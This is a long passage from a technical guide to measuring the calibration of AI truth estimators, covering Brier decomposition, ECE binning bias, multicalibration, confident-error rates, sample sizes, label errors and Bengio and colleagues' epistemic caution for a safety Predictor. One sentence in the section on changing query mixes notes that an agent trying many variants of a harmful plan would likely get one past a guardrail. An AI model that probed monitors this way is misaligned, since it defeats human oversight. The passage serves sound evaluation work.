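Suppose the model assigns probability pₖ to a group of statements, and a share fₖ of them are true. Their average squared error is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), by the same algebra as before with fₖ in place of q. The first term measures miscalibration. The second term comes from the mixture of true and false statements within the group, and no single probability for the whole group could remove it.

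Now let f be the base rate of the whole test set. The overall mixture, f(1 − f), is the average mixture within the groups plus the spread between them, Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)². *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses this step, which is the law of total variance. Substituting it gives

Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f),

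or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. The name "reliability" is unfortunate, since a *low* value is good.

For the hundred statements, the base rate is 45 in 100.

- Reliability is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.005.
- Resolution is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625.
- Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.

The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Miscalibration accounts for 0.005 of it, and the other 0.185 arises because the estimator put true and false statements in the same groups.

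Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is also a difference between Brier scores. An estimator that always reported the base rate of 0.45 would score 0.2475, which is the uncertainty. Correcting the estimates of 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the actual score from 0.19 to 0.185, and this difference of 0.005 is the reliability. The corrected score is 0.0625 lower than the base-rate score, and that difference is the resolution. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score can be split into these three parts.

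As the forecasters Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction such as temperature scaling can in principle always fix reliability, but it can't improve resolution. The estimator needs more information for resolution to improve. Resolution also doesn't depend on whether high estimates go with true statements or false ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that reports 0 for every true statement and 1 for every false one. The model's resolution is as high as possible, and only the reliability term, which equals 1, shows the error.

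When the probabilities are all different, testers have to put them into bins first, and then the parts no longer add up to the Brier score. With two bins divided at 0.5, B's parts add up to 0.214, but its Brier score is 0.122. Siegert explains that this happens because the calculation treats every probability in a bin as if it were the bin's average. B's probabilities of 0.10 for Lisbon and 0.45 for Kilimanjaro are therefore treated as equal. Calculating the parts as differences between scores avoids the mismatch.

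### What the bins do to ECE

Exact ECE limits the average loss from taking a model's probabilities at face value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider someone who chooses whichever action would be best if the probabilities were correct. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, they lose at most twice the ECE on average, compared with the best way of using the same probabilities. An ECE of 0.05 therefore limits the average loss to 0.10 per decision, whatever the decision is.

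But testers hardly ever have the exact ECE. It requires the share of true statements at each separate probability, and an estimator may never return the same probability twice. Binning solves this problem by pretending that nearby values are equal, and the answer then depends on the bins. The ten-statement example gives these results with bins of equal width:

| Number of bins | ECE of A | ECE of B | Lower ECE |
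|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.025 | A |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.075 | B |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.275 | A |

With one bin, A's errors on Venus and the Great Wall cancel. With ten bins, most of B's statements are alone in their bins, so a true statement rated 0.80 counts as an error of 0.20. The number of bins also matters on larger test sets. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. There is no agreed number of bins. The medical paper uses 15 and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses 10.

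Using too few bins makes ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) used 15 bins to measure an image classifier's calibration error and found it was about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

Using too many bins for the size of the test makes ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated estimator gives 20 statements a probability of 0.7, on average 14 will be true, but in a given test it might be 12 or 17, and the typical gap is about 0.08. ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so these chance deviations don't cancel out across bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 and the customary 15 bins, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias is worst for perfectly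 calibrated models, which makes perfect calibration hard to demonstrate.

This bias can lead to wrong choices. When Roelofs and colleagues used the ordinary binned ECE to choose a correction method for ten image classifiers, they chose the best method for three of them. They chose the best method for seven when they used their own version, which puts the same number of cases in every bin and uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from one bin to the next. Putting the same number of cases in every bin reduces the bias on its own. A tester can also simulate the bias by treating the estimator's probabilities as correct, drawing truth values from them many times, and recording the ECE each time. A measured ECE within the range of the simulated values is no evidence of miscalibration.

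*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without assumptions about how calibration varies with p, no estimate of the squared version of ECE is reliable in every case, however large the sample. If a model's outputs include a range around 0.5, every estimate is off by at least 0.125 on average in at least one case.

Their alternative uses no bins. It sorts the statements by probability, multiplies each statement's error, y − p, by its neighbour's, and averages the products. For a calibrated estimator, positive and negative products cancel on average. If two neighbours both have probability 0.8 but only 70% of such statements are true, the average product is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. On average, this measure never overstates the squared ECE, and it understates it only slightly unless miscalibration changes sharply between nearby probabilities.

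### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

ECE can jump after a tiny change in predictions, even when it is computed exactly. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one false and one true. A predictor that reports 0.5 for both is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If it instead reports 0.499 for the false case and 0.501 for the true one, its exact ECE rises to 0.499, even though the predictor has become slightly more informative and no user would notice the change. Binning doesn't help much, because the result depends on whether the number of equal bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both reports in the middle bin, for a binned ECE of 0, while an even number puts a boundary between them at 0.5, for a binned ECE of almost 0.5.

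Błasiok and colleagues instead propose measuring how far the probabilities would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. If f is the predictor and g ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictors, the distance from calibration is the smallest possible average of |f(x) − g(x)|. In the two-case example it is 0.001, since moving both reports back to 0.5 would make them perfectly calibrated.

For the hundred statements, the distance is 0.05, the same as the ECE. Lowering 0.8 to 0.7 on half the statements makes the estimator calibrated and moves its probabilities by 0.05 on average. No calibrated predictor can be closer, because its probabilities must average 0.45, the base rate, while the estimator's average 0.50. In general, the distance never exceeds the exact ECE and can be far smaller.

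This seems the right definition of being nearly calibrated, but it is hard to compute. It involves a search over every way of grouping the statements, and *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding the exact answer is NP-hard. A fast general method is therefore unlikely, so testers need an approximation.

One such measure, *smooth calibration error*, is the largest average of w(p)(y − p) that any weighting w(p) can give, provided w stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p does. Without the limit on how fast w changes, the result is the exact ECE. In the two-case example, the exact ECE is large because w can jump from −1 at 0.499 to +1 at 0.501. Smooth calibration error doesn't allow that jump, so the error drops to 0.0005.

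For testers who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This makes binned ECE an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins, however, it adds 0.1, twice the whole error in the hundred-statement example, and narrower bins make the estimate noisy again. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that any measure that uses only the probabilities and the truth values can approximate the distance only loosely. Their interval measure, for example, could give something like 0.1 when the true distance is 0.01. These measures are safer than ECE when small changes matter, but they can't establish which of two models is better calibrated when the errors are 0.02 and 0.03.

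### Opposite errors in a pooled test set

Finer bins and smoother measures can't reveal errors that cancel out among statements given the same probability. Suppose an estimator gives 0.7 to 100 statements about chemistry and 100 about history. If 90 of the chemistry statements and 50 of the history statements are true, then 70% of all 200 are true and the ECE is zero. But the estimates are 0.2 too low for chemistry and 0.2 too high for history.

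Language models make errors of this kind. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations, but consistently underconfident on easier science and reading questions. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports calibration error within each data source that averages 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure. The models were overconfident on general-knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar. The gap is larger for TypeSafe's Jev, which has a pooled ECE of 0.047 and a median ECE of 0.168 on single benchmarks, according to *Just Ask Jev* (2026). Small benchmarks inflate the median somewhat, for the reason given above.

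Höltgen gives a reason why the choice of groups matters. If a model is calibrated on a set of statements, a user can work out how many are true but not which ones. That is enough to predict the total payoff if every statement has the same stakes. If a few statements matter much more than the rest, calibration over the whole set guarantees very little about them.

*Multicalibration* requires an estimator to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The term comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which dealt with fairness to parts of a population. Among the statements in a group that are given the same probability, the share that are true must be within a tolerance α of that probability. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for tumours. If it gives some patients a 63% chance of malignancy and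 the tolerance is 0.05, then between 58% and 68% of them must have a malignant tumour, and this must hold separately among Black, Asian and Latine patients. Groups may overlap, so for a truth estimator one statement could belong to groups based on its subject, its language and its source.

The groups must be recognisable without knowing which statements are true. Calibration among the true statements alone, for example, would require a probability of 1 for each. Requiring calibration within a demanding collection of groups protects minorities, and it also rules out the base-rate predictor whenever two groups have different base rates. In the chemistry and history example, that predictor would report 0.7 for every statement in both subjects. Gopalan and Hu describe a much stronger result, that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups guarantees good predictions for many different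 loss functions at once.

To measure multicalibration, a tester can calculate ECE in each group and report the worst. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does this because measures that weight groups by size can overlook small ones. A group with 1% of the statements and an error of 0.4 adds only 0.004 to an overall average. But ECE is noisiest in small groups, and the highest of many noisy values will be large even for a perfectly calibrated model. It is therefore especially important to compare the worst-group ECE with the simulated range for a calibrated model. Choosing groups in advance can also miss the ones that matter, so *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) learns from the data where a model is over- or underconfident. It found pronounced hidden regions of both for some pairs of model and dataset, and hardly any for others.

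### Why ECE can't rank two models

The base-rate predictor has an ECE of zero, so a ranking by ECE alone would put a useless model first. Many papers report accuracy next to ECE to prevent this, but Chidambaram and Ge showed that this isn't enough. They took an image classifier that was right on 85.14% of test images, measured its accuracy on 10,000 images set aside for the purpose, and used that figure as the confidence for all its other answers. Its answers and accuracy stayed the same, but its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the standard correction methods they tried. The confidence figures, however, no longer distinguished likely mistakes from safe answers. This loss showed up in log loss, which rose from 0.65 to 1.45, and in the Brier score, which rose from 0.227 to 0.275.

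Ferrer and Ramos add that reporting ECE and error rate separately often doesn't show which model to deploy, because one model may have the lower ECE and the other the lower error rate. A proper score allows a direct comparison because it measures both calibration and discrimination. They also argue that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose whether a model needs a correction, and not to evaluate models, because a somewhat miscalibrated model can still lead to good decisions.

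They are right about ranking. The stronger claim is harder to accept when users act directly on a truth estimator's probabilities. In the hundred-statement example, a user who wants to act only above 0.75 will act on all 50 statements rated 0.8, but would be better off not acting on them. The reliability diagram shows this problem, but the Brier score of 0.19 does not.

Proper scores are comparable only on the same statements, because their uncertainty term depends on the base rate. On a set where 95% of statements are true, always reporting 0.95 earns a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks far better than B's 0.122. Dividing each score by the base-rate predictor's score on the same set removes most of this effect. An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An estimator that assigned a probability of about 0.57 to the right answer on all ten statements would have no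 wrong verdicts, yet its Brier score would match that of A, which assigned probabilities near 1 to two false statements.

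## Measuring confident errors

An average over a whole test set can hide serious errors at high confidence. Suppose an estimator gives verdicts on 10,000 statements. It is perfectly calibrated on 9,500 of them, but on the other 500 it reports 0.99 confidence and is right only 90% of the time. Those 500 are 5% of the set, and their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 0.09, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, which most testers would consider excellent. But at 0.99 confidence, the estimator should have made about 5 errors in those 500 verdicts, and it made 50.

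Proper scores barely change either. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.90 on those 500 verdicts adds only about 0.0004 to the Brier score and 0.007 to log loss, because these scores average over every statement and the other 95% don't have this problem. But someone who acts only on verdicts reported at 0.99 never uses the other 9,500, and encounters ten times as many errors as expected at that confidence.

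The remedy is to count those errors directly. A *confident error* is a wrong verdict given with confidence at or above a threshold, which the tester should state. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same definition in its search for the model components that cause such errors. With a threshold of 0.9, A makes two confident errors on the ten statements and B makes none.

### Two denominators

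The 50 confident errors are 10% of the confident answers and 0.5% of all statements. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of accepted answers that are wrong *selective risk* and the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong *generalized risk*. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, here 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

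The 10% is the relevant figure for somebody who has just received a confident answer, such as a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted (Traub and colleagues' example). Somebody running the system needs the 0.5% to estimate how many undetected failures to expect per 10,000 statements.

Either figure can mislead on its own. An estimator can lower its confident errors as a share of all statements by being confident less often, and can bring that share to zero by never being confident. Being confident less often doesn't in itself lower the errors' share of confident answers, but that share can rest on very few cases. At a threshold of 0.97, A has six confident verdicts, and the one on Venus is wrong, so its rate is 1 in 6 of the confident answers and 1 in 10 of all statements. B has no verdicts that confident, so its rate is 0 as a share of all statements and undefined as a share of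 confident answers. A tester should report both rates, along with coverage.

Published figures divide confident errors by either all answers or only the confident ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that 67.9% of all factual answers from a small model running on the user's own device were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The model's average stated confidence was 98.8, so dividing by confident answers would give nearly the same figure. In *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were, so about 80% of their confident predictions were wrong.

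The denominator of an overconfidence rate is sometimes unclear. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines the rate as a share of all responses, but describes GPT-4o's result as 15.22% of the strongly worded responses. If half the responses were strongly worded, 15% of all responses would equal 30% of the strongly worded ones.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, found that 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. This percentage covers only wrong answers, so it describes the errors but doesn't measure calibration. An estimator that reports a confidence of 90 for 1,000 verdicts and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, yet all of its errors have a confidence above 80.

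### Belief in falsehoods and denial of truths

A confident error is either a false statement rated near 1 or a true statement rated near 0. Estimator A made one of each, rating the Great Wall statement 0.95 and the Venus statement 0.02. Counting the two types separately is useful because they can have very different consequences. For example, an estimator might screen an AI agent's actions by rating the statement "this action will cause harm". Rating it near 1 when it is false blocks a harmless action, while rating it near 0 when it is true lets a harmful action through.

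Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on errors in which a model denies a true statement. Their safety theorem covers harms that would require many coordinated errors of this kind, or very large ones. It doesn't cover harm from honest, isolated mistakes, so testers still have to measure how often those happen.

When true statements are rare, even a separate error rate for confident denials can be low while the estimator confidently denies many of the true statements. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The estimator gives 9,900 of the actions a probability of harm below 0.05, including 10 of the harmful ones. Only about 0.1% of these confident denials are wrong, but they cover half of the harmful actions. The tester should therefore also report the share of true statements that the estimator confidently denies.

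### The confidence classifier and epistemic caution

To turn probabilities into answers, Bengio and colleagues define a *confidence classifier*, a probability predictor with two thresholds. It answers True at or above the upper threshold, False at or below the lower one, and Unknown in between. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05, A never answers Unknown, while B answers True for the statement about water, False for the one about the Moon, and Unknown for the other eight.

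(Unknown is different from *noprediction*, the symbol that the software around the Predictor returns when an answer looks too dangerous to release. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives a 55% chance that a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The software withholds that figure because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would cause harm.)

The paper's condition on confident answers is *ρ-epistemic caution*, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Let Q be the Predictor's output and P the exact Bayesian posterior it is meant to approximate. A query is a failure at level ρ if

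Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and P(y | x) < 1 − ρ,

or

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and P(y | x) > ρ.

The rest of the definition concerns how often failures occur. Let λ be a distribution over queries, and let Qₜ be the Predictor after an amount t of training compute. The Predictors are ρ-epistemically cautious under λ if the probability that a query is a failure goes to 0 as t increases. They are epistemically cautious if this holds for every ρ between 0 and 1. A single Predictor with finite training is (ρ, ε)-epistemically cautious if the probability of a failure is at most ε.

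At ρ = 0.1, the model fails if it reports a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10.

| Predictor's output | Ideal posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | No |
| 0.94 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No |

An output of 0.999 with a posterior of 0.91 passes at ρ = 0.1, although it understates the chance of error ninetyfold. It fails at ρ = 0.05. An output of 0.94 with a posterior of 0.30 also passes at ρ = 0.1, because 0.94 isn't confident enough to count, but it fails at ρ = 0.2. The full definition therefore covers every ρ. An output near 1 fails at some ρ whenever the posterior chance that the statement is false is more than twice the chance the Predictor reports. The same applies to outputs near 0, with the chance that the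 statement is true.

The last row passes at every ρ. A Predictor that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly cautious, so the paper calls a Predictor accurate only if it also approaches the posterior and covers the intended meaning of the statements.

### Why failures become rare with training

Proposition 4.14 of the paper states that a Predictor with enough training is epistemically cautious. The proof uses the fact that every failure is a query on which |Q − P| is greater than ρ/2. At ρ = 0.1, for example, a failure has one of the two numbers above 0.95 and the other below 0.90, or one below 0.05 and the other above 0.10, so they differ by more than 0.05.

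Under Assumption 4.13, there are margins δₜ, shrinking to 0 as training continues, such that the probability of a query whose gap |Qₜ − P| exceeds δₜ also goes to 0. Once δₜ drops below ρ/2, any query with a gap above ρ/2 also has a gap above δₜ. Failures are therefore no more probable than queries with a gap above δₜ, so the probability of failure goes to 0.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. If a Predictor comes to agree with the posterior on almost every query, it can't go on confidently disagreeing with it on many. It is harder to establish that training will produce this agreement. The paper requires an objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but training can stall far from a minimum. The proposition also gives no convergence rate, so nobody can use it to calculate how much compute would bring failures below one query in a thousand.

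Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for approximation error. For example, if the Predictor is within 0.02 of the posterior on nearly all queries, an output above 0.97 is good evidence that the posterior is above 0.95. But they leave the size of that error to future work. They also acknowledge that the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

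### What a labelled test can estimate

A tester can't identify failures of caution from labels alone, because a failure of caution means being more confident than the posterior, the probability justified by the evidence. If the output and the posterior are both 0.97 and the statement is false, the Predictor has made a confident error but not a failure of caution. If the output is 0.97, the posterior is 0.85 and the statement is true, the verdict is right but the Predictor was still overconfident given its evidence. If the posterior is calibrated, the verdict will be right in 85% of cases with that output and posterior.

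What a test can estimate is the confident-error rate, and caution does put a limit on that if the posterior is calibrated. Let c be the share of statements with outputs above 1 − ρ/2 or below ρ/2. Outside the failures, the posterior gives each of these verdicts at most a chance ρ of being wrong. Failures make up at most a share ε of all statements. Confident errors are therefore at most

ρc + ε

of all statements. With ρ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.006. The estimator with 50 errors in 500 confident answers had a rate of 0.005, so it would pass if none of its other outputs were that extreme. A tester who cares about the difference between 90% and 99% needs a smaller ρ.

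If the measured rate is clearly above the limit, either the Predictor isn't cautious or its posterior poorly reflects what is true. The tester can't tell which from the labels alone, but can test caution directly on small problems with a known posterior. If the posterior for an explanation is 0.8, an output of 0.97 is a failure at ρ = 0.1, whether or not the explanation turns out to be right. But good results on such problems are only weak evidence that the Predictor is cautious on open-ended questions.

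### How many confident answers a test needs

A good estimator may make no confident errors at all in a test, but this doesn't mean its error rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because none of a few patients had side effects. B was right on all four statements where its confidence was at least 0.9, but by the exact limit, its true error rate on such statements could still be as high as 53%.

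To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 confident answers without an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure as 2,995. This is a minimum, because the test fails after a single error. Even an estimator with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 confident answers without an error. If the tester allows for one error, the number needed rises to about 4,740.

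These figures are counts of confident answers. If an estimator is confident on only 5% of statements, the tester needs 60,000 statements to get 3,000 confident answers. If the tester uses only 3,000 statements and finds no confident errors, the tester can conclude that such errors occur on less than 0.1% of all statements. But only about 150 of the answers would be confident, so the upper limit on the share of confident answers that are wrong would be 2%.

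Testing several subjects requires more answers. If the tester wants 95% confidence that the limits for ten subjects all hold, a simple method is to give each limit an equal share of the 5% chance of being wrong, or 0.5%. Each subject then needs about 5,300 confident answers without an error.

The 3/n rule also assumes a fixed rule for accepting answers and independent trials, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out. If a tester chose the lowest threshold with no errors above it and then applied 3/n to the same answers, the resulting limit would be too low. Choosing the threshold on one set of statements and counting errors on another avoids this problem.

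Independence is harder to achieve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If the passage is difficult for a model, it may get many of those questions wrong. Similarly, a set of 3,000 statements might contain 300 facts, each worded ten ways. If the estimator treats every wording of a fact alike, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the limit is 1% rather than 0.1%.

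Rewording also does not reliably expose confident errors. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) measured how far small disturbances moved models' internal states on true-or-false factual questions. Overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive to these disturbances than confident correct answers, so some may be quite stable.

The usual error bar, ±1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), shrinks to zero when there are no errors, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including a Bayesian one that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. They consider exact limits like the one above generally too wide. When a test finds no errors, though, the two limits are nearly the same, because the Bayesian limit equals the exact limit for n + 1 answers.

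### Wrong labels

Suppose the true rate of confident errors is 0.1%, but 1% of the labels are wrong at random. Among 3,000 confident answers, there are 3 real errors. About 30 right answers also look like errors because their labels are wrong, so the measured rate is about 1.1%. A perfect estimator would have a measured rate of 1.0%. If e is the share of wrong labels,

measured rate = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

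A bigger test makes the 1.1% estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 0.1%. The tester can solve the equation for r, but only with a very accurate value of e. If the tester thinks e is 0.8%, r comes out at about 0.3%, and at 1.2% it comes out negative.

In many popular tests, more than 1% of questions or labels are faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) checked samples from fifteen such tests and found faults in 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in up to 30% of the examples in reading tests. One mathematics question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2. On most of the fifteen tests, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

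Wrong labels matter most among high-confidence answers, because a good estimator will be confident and right about many of the mislabeled statements. After a provisional correction to the six-lab audit's scoring, the share of wrong answers with stated confidence above 80 fell from 72% to about 50%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* therefore advises against quoting either figure without specifying the scoring.

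The practical solution is to recheck every apparent confident error by hand, which in the example means about 33 statements instead of 3,000. Vendrow and colleagues similarly inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong. But this can only remove errors from the count. If the person labelling the ten statements had believed the myth about the Great Wall, A's 0.95 would have counted as right, and nobody would have rechecked it. The tester should therefore also check a random sample of the confident answers that look right.

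Label errors aren't always random. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automatic labels based on whether an answer sticks to a reference text tended to count correct extra detail as hallucination. Removing the extra detail reduced the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older tests in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many generated variants, so a single bad label can count many times.

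### Ambiguous statements

Some statements have no single right label. "A day on Venus is longer than a year on Venus" is true if a day means one turn on the planet's axis, which takes about 243 Earth days, because Venus orbits the Sun in about 225. It is false if a day means the time from one sunrise to the next, which is about 117 Earth days. The wording in the ten-statement example avoids this problem.

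Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to represent such ambiguity as uncertainty. Under their condition of *semantic coverage*, it should not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. If both readings of the Venus statement are plausible, the output should be in the middle. An output of 0.99 would be a fault even if the label were True.

Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from their tests. This makes sense for measuring knowledge, but real users will still ask ambiguous questions. A tester can put ambiguous statements in a separate, unlabeled set and measure how often the estimator answers confidently.

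### Changes in the questions asked

A confident-error rate applies only to the mix of statements in the test. Suppose an estimator's confident answers are wrong 0.1% of the time on easy statements and 5% of the time on hard ones. If 2% of its confident answers in a test are on hard statements, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If users submit harder statements and that share rises to 50%, the rate rises to about 2.6%, although the estimator hasn't changed.

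Current models adjust their confidence to difficulty, but not enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes a task with four levels of difficulty, set by the margin of error allowed, in years. At the easiest level, with a margin of 20 years, models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. At the hardest level, they reported 34.2% confidence and were right less often than that. A test with too many easy questions could therefore make a model look underconfident when it is overconfident on the questions users ask.

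Epistemic caution has the same limitation, because its guarantee holds for the distribution λ of queries in deployment. A tester can sample statements from real use, report the rate of confident errors for each kind, and repeat the test when the mix changes. Such testing is harder when the supervised system chooses the queries. If a guardrail confidently classifies one in 1,000 harmful actions as harmless, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variants of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees.

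## Epistemic correctness curves and the rejection threshold

A confident-error rate describes a truth estimator at a single threshold, but different users need different thresholds. An *epistemic correctness curve* covers all of them by plotting the share of accepted answers that are right against the rejection threshold τ, the confidence below which the answer becomes Unknown. The name isn't standard. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) used the same kind of plot for image classifiers and called it an accuracy versus confidence curve.

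To draw the curve, a tester runs the estimator once on statements whose truth is known, then goes through these steps for each τ from 0.5 to 1:

1. Answer True if p is at least τ, False if p is at most 1 − τ, and Unknown otherwise.
2. Divide the number of right answers by the number of accepted answers. This is the height of the curve at τ.
3. Divide the number of accepted answers by the number of statements. This is the coverage, which belongs beside the curve.

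The curve can only change at confidence values that the estimator actually returned, so the tester needs no other thresholds. It stops at the highest of those values, because above it there are no accepted answers to count. (At τ = 0.5, a p of exactly 0.5 qualifies as both True and False, so the tester has to settle on one of them in advance.)

Some systems that can decline to answer need more than one run. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that some models learn to reject and to classify at the same time, and that changing their rejection rate can mean retraining them from scratch.

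### The curves of A and B

Here are the right answers out of the accepted answers for the two estimators in the ten-statement example.

| τ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8/10 (80%) | 7/10 (70%) |
| 0.6 | 8/10 (80%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| 0.7 | 8/10 (80%) | 7/7 (100%) |
| 0.8 | 8/10 (80%) | 6/6 (100%) |
| 0.9 | 8/10 (80%) | 4/4 (100%) |
| 0.95 | 8/10 (80%) | 2/2 (100%) |
| 0.96 | 7/8 (88%) | no answers |
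| 0.97 | 5/6 (83%) | no answers |
| 0.98 | 3/4 (75%) | no answers |
| 0.99 | 2/2 (100%) | no answers |

B's three wrong verdicts have its three lowest confidences, so its curve reaches 100% by τ = 0.7. Raising τ further would reject correct verdicts without improving the curve on these statements.

A's curve is flat up to 0.95, since A is never less confident than that, and then it goes up, down and up again. Each time the threshold rises past some answers' confidence, those answers are removed. The curve rises if they were less accurate than the accepted answers overall, and falls if they were more accurate. The step from 0.95 to 0.96 removes one right answer (the Danube) and one wrong one (the Great Wall). That is 50% accuracy, compared with 80% for all of A's answers, so the curve rises. The next two steps remove Kilimanjaro, 91, 97 and Lisbon, all of them right, while the wrong verdict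 on Venus stays in at 0.98, so the share of right answers drops from 88% to 75%. The last step removes Venus, and the curve rises again.

This matters to anyone who reads a threshold off the curve. A user who wants 85% of answers to be right could pick 0.96 for A. If the user then raised the threshold to 0.98 to be safe, a quarter of the answers would be wrong.

The 100% at the right end of A's curve comes from only two statements, the ones about water and the Moon. By the exact limit for zero errors, A's true error rate at that threshold could be as high as 78%. Every epistemic correctness curve has this problem to some degree, because the number of accepted answers shrinks towards the right, the end careful users look at. The tester can plot an interval around the curve, or stop drawing it when too few answers remain.

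### What calibration guarantees

If an estimator is calibrated, its curve lies on or above the line where correctness equals τ, and it never falls.

At confidence c, a calibrated model answers True to statements it gives probability c and False to statements it gives probability 1 − c. A share c of the first group are true and a share c of the second are false, so a share c of the verdicts at each confidence level are right. The accepted answers all have confidence of at least τ, so on average at least a share τ of them are right, and the curve lies on or above the line.

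Raising the threshold from τ to a higher value τ′ removes only answers with confidence below τ′, so less than a share τ′ of them were right. At least a share τ′ of the remaining answers are right. The old accepted set contained both groups, so its share of right answers can't have been higher than that of the remaining answers, and the curve therefore never falls as the threshold rises.

A calibrated estimator's curve usually lies well above the line. For example, if its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of right answers at threshold τ is (1 + τ)/2, which is 95% at τ = 0.9. An estimator with the same spread of confidence but only 90% right answers at that threshold would be overconfident, even though its curve would be on the line there.

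The proof is about long-run frequencies, so a calibrated estimator's curve can still dip in a small test by bad luck. A's curve is below the line at 0.95, where only 80% of its answers are right. If A's confidences were correct, it would average 0.3 errors in ten statements and make two or more about 3% of the time. So luck is a possible explanation for the dip, but not a very good one.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* states without proof that the curve should rise, and gives an example of what happens when confidence is badly off. Its networks learned to recognise handwritten digits and were then tested on a mix of digits and letters. A network that can only name digits gets every letter wrong, so it should have low confidence on letters. MC-dropout, a common method that averages a network's outputs while randomly switching off parts of it, still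 had low accuracy at high thresholds. Averaging several separately trained networks worked much better.

### Miscalibrated estimators with good curves

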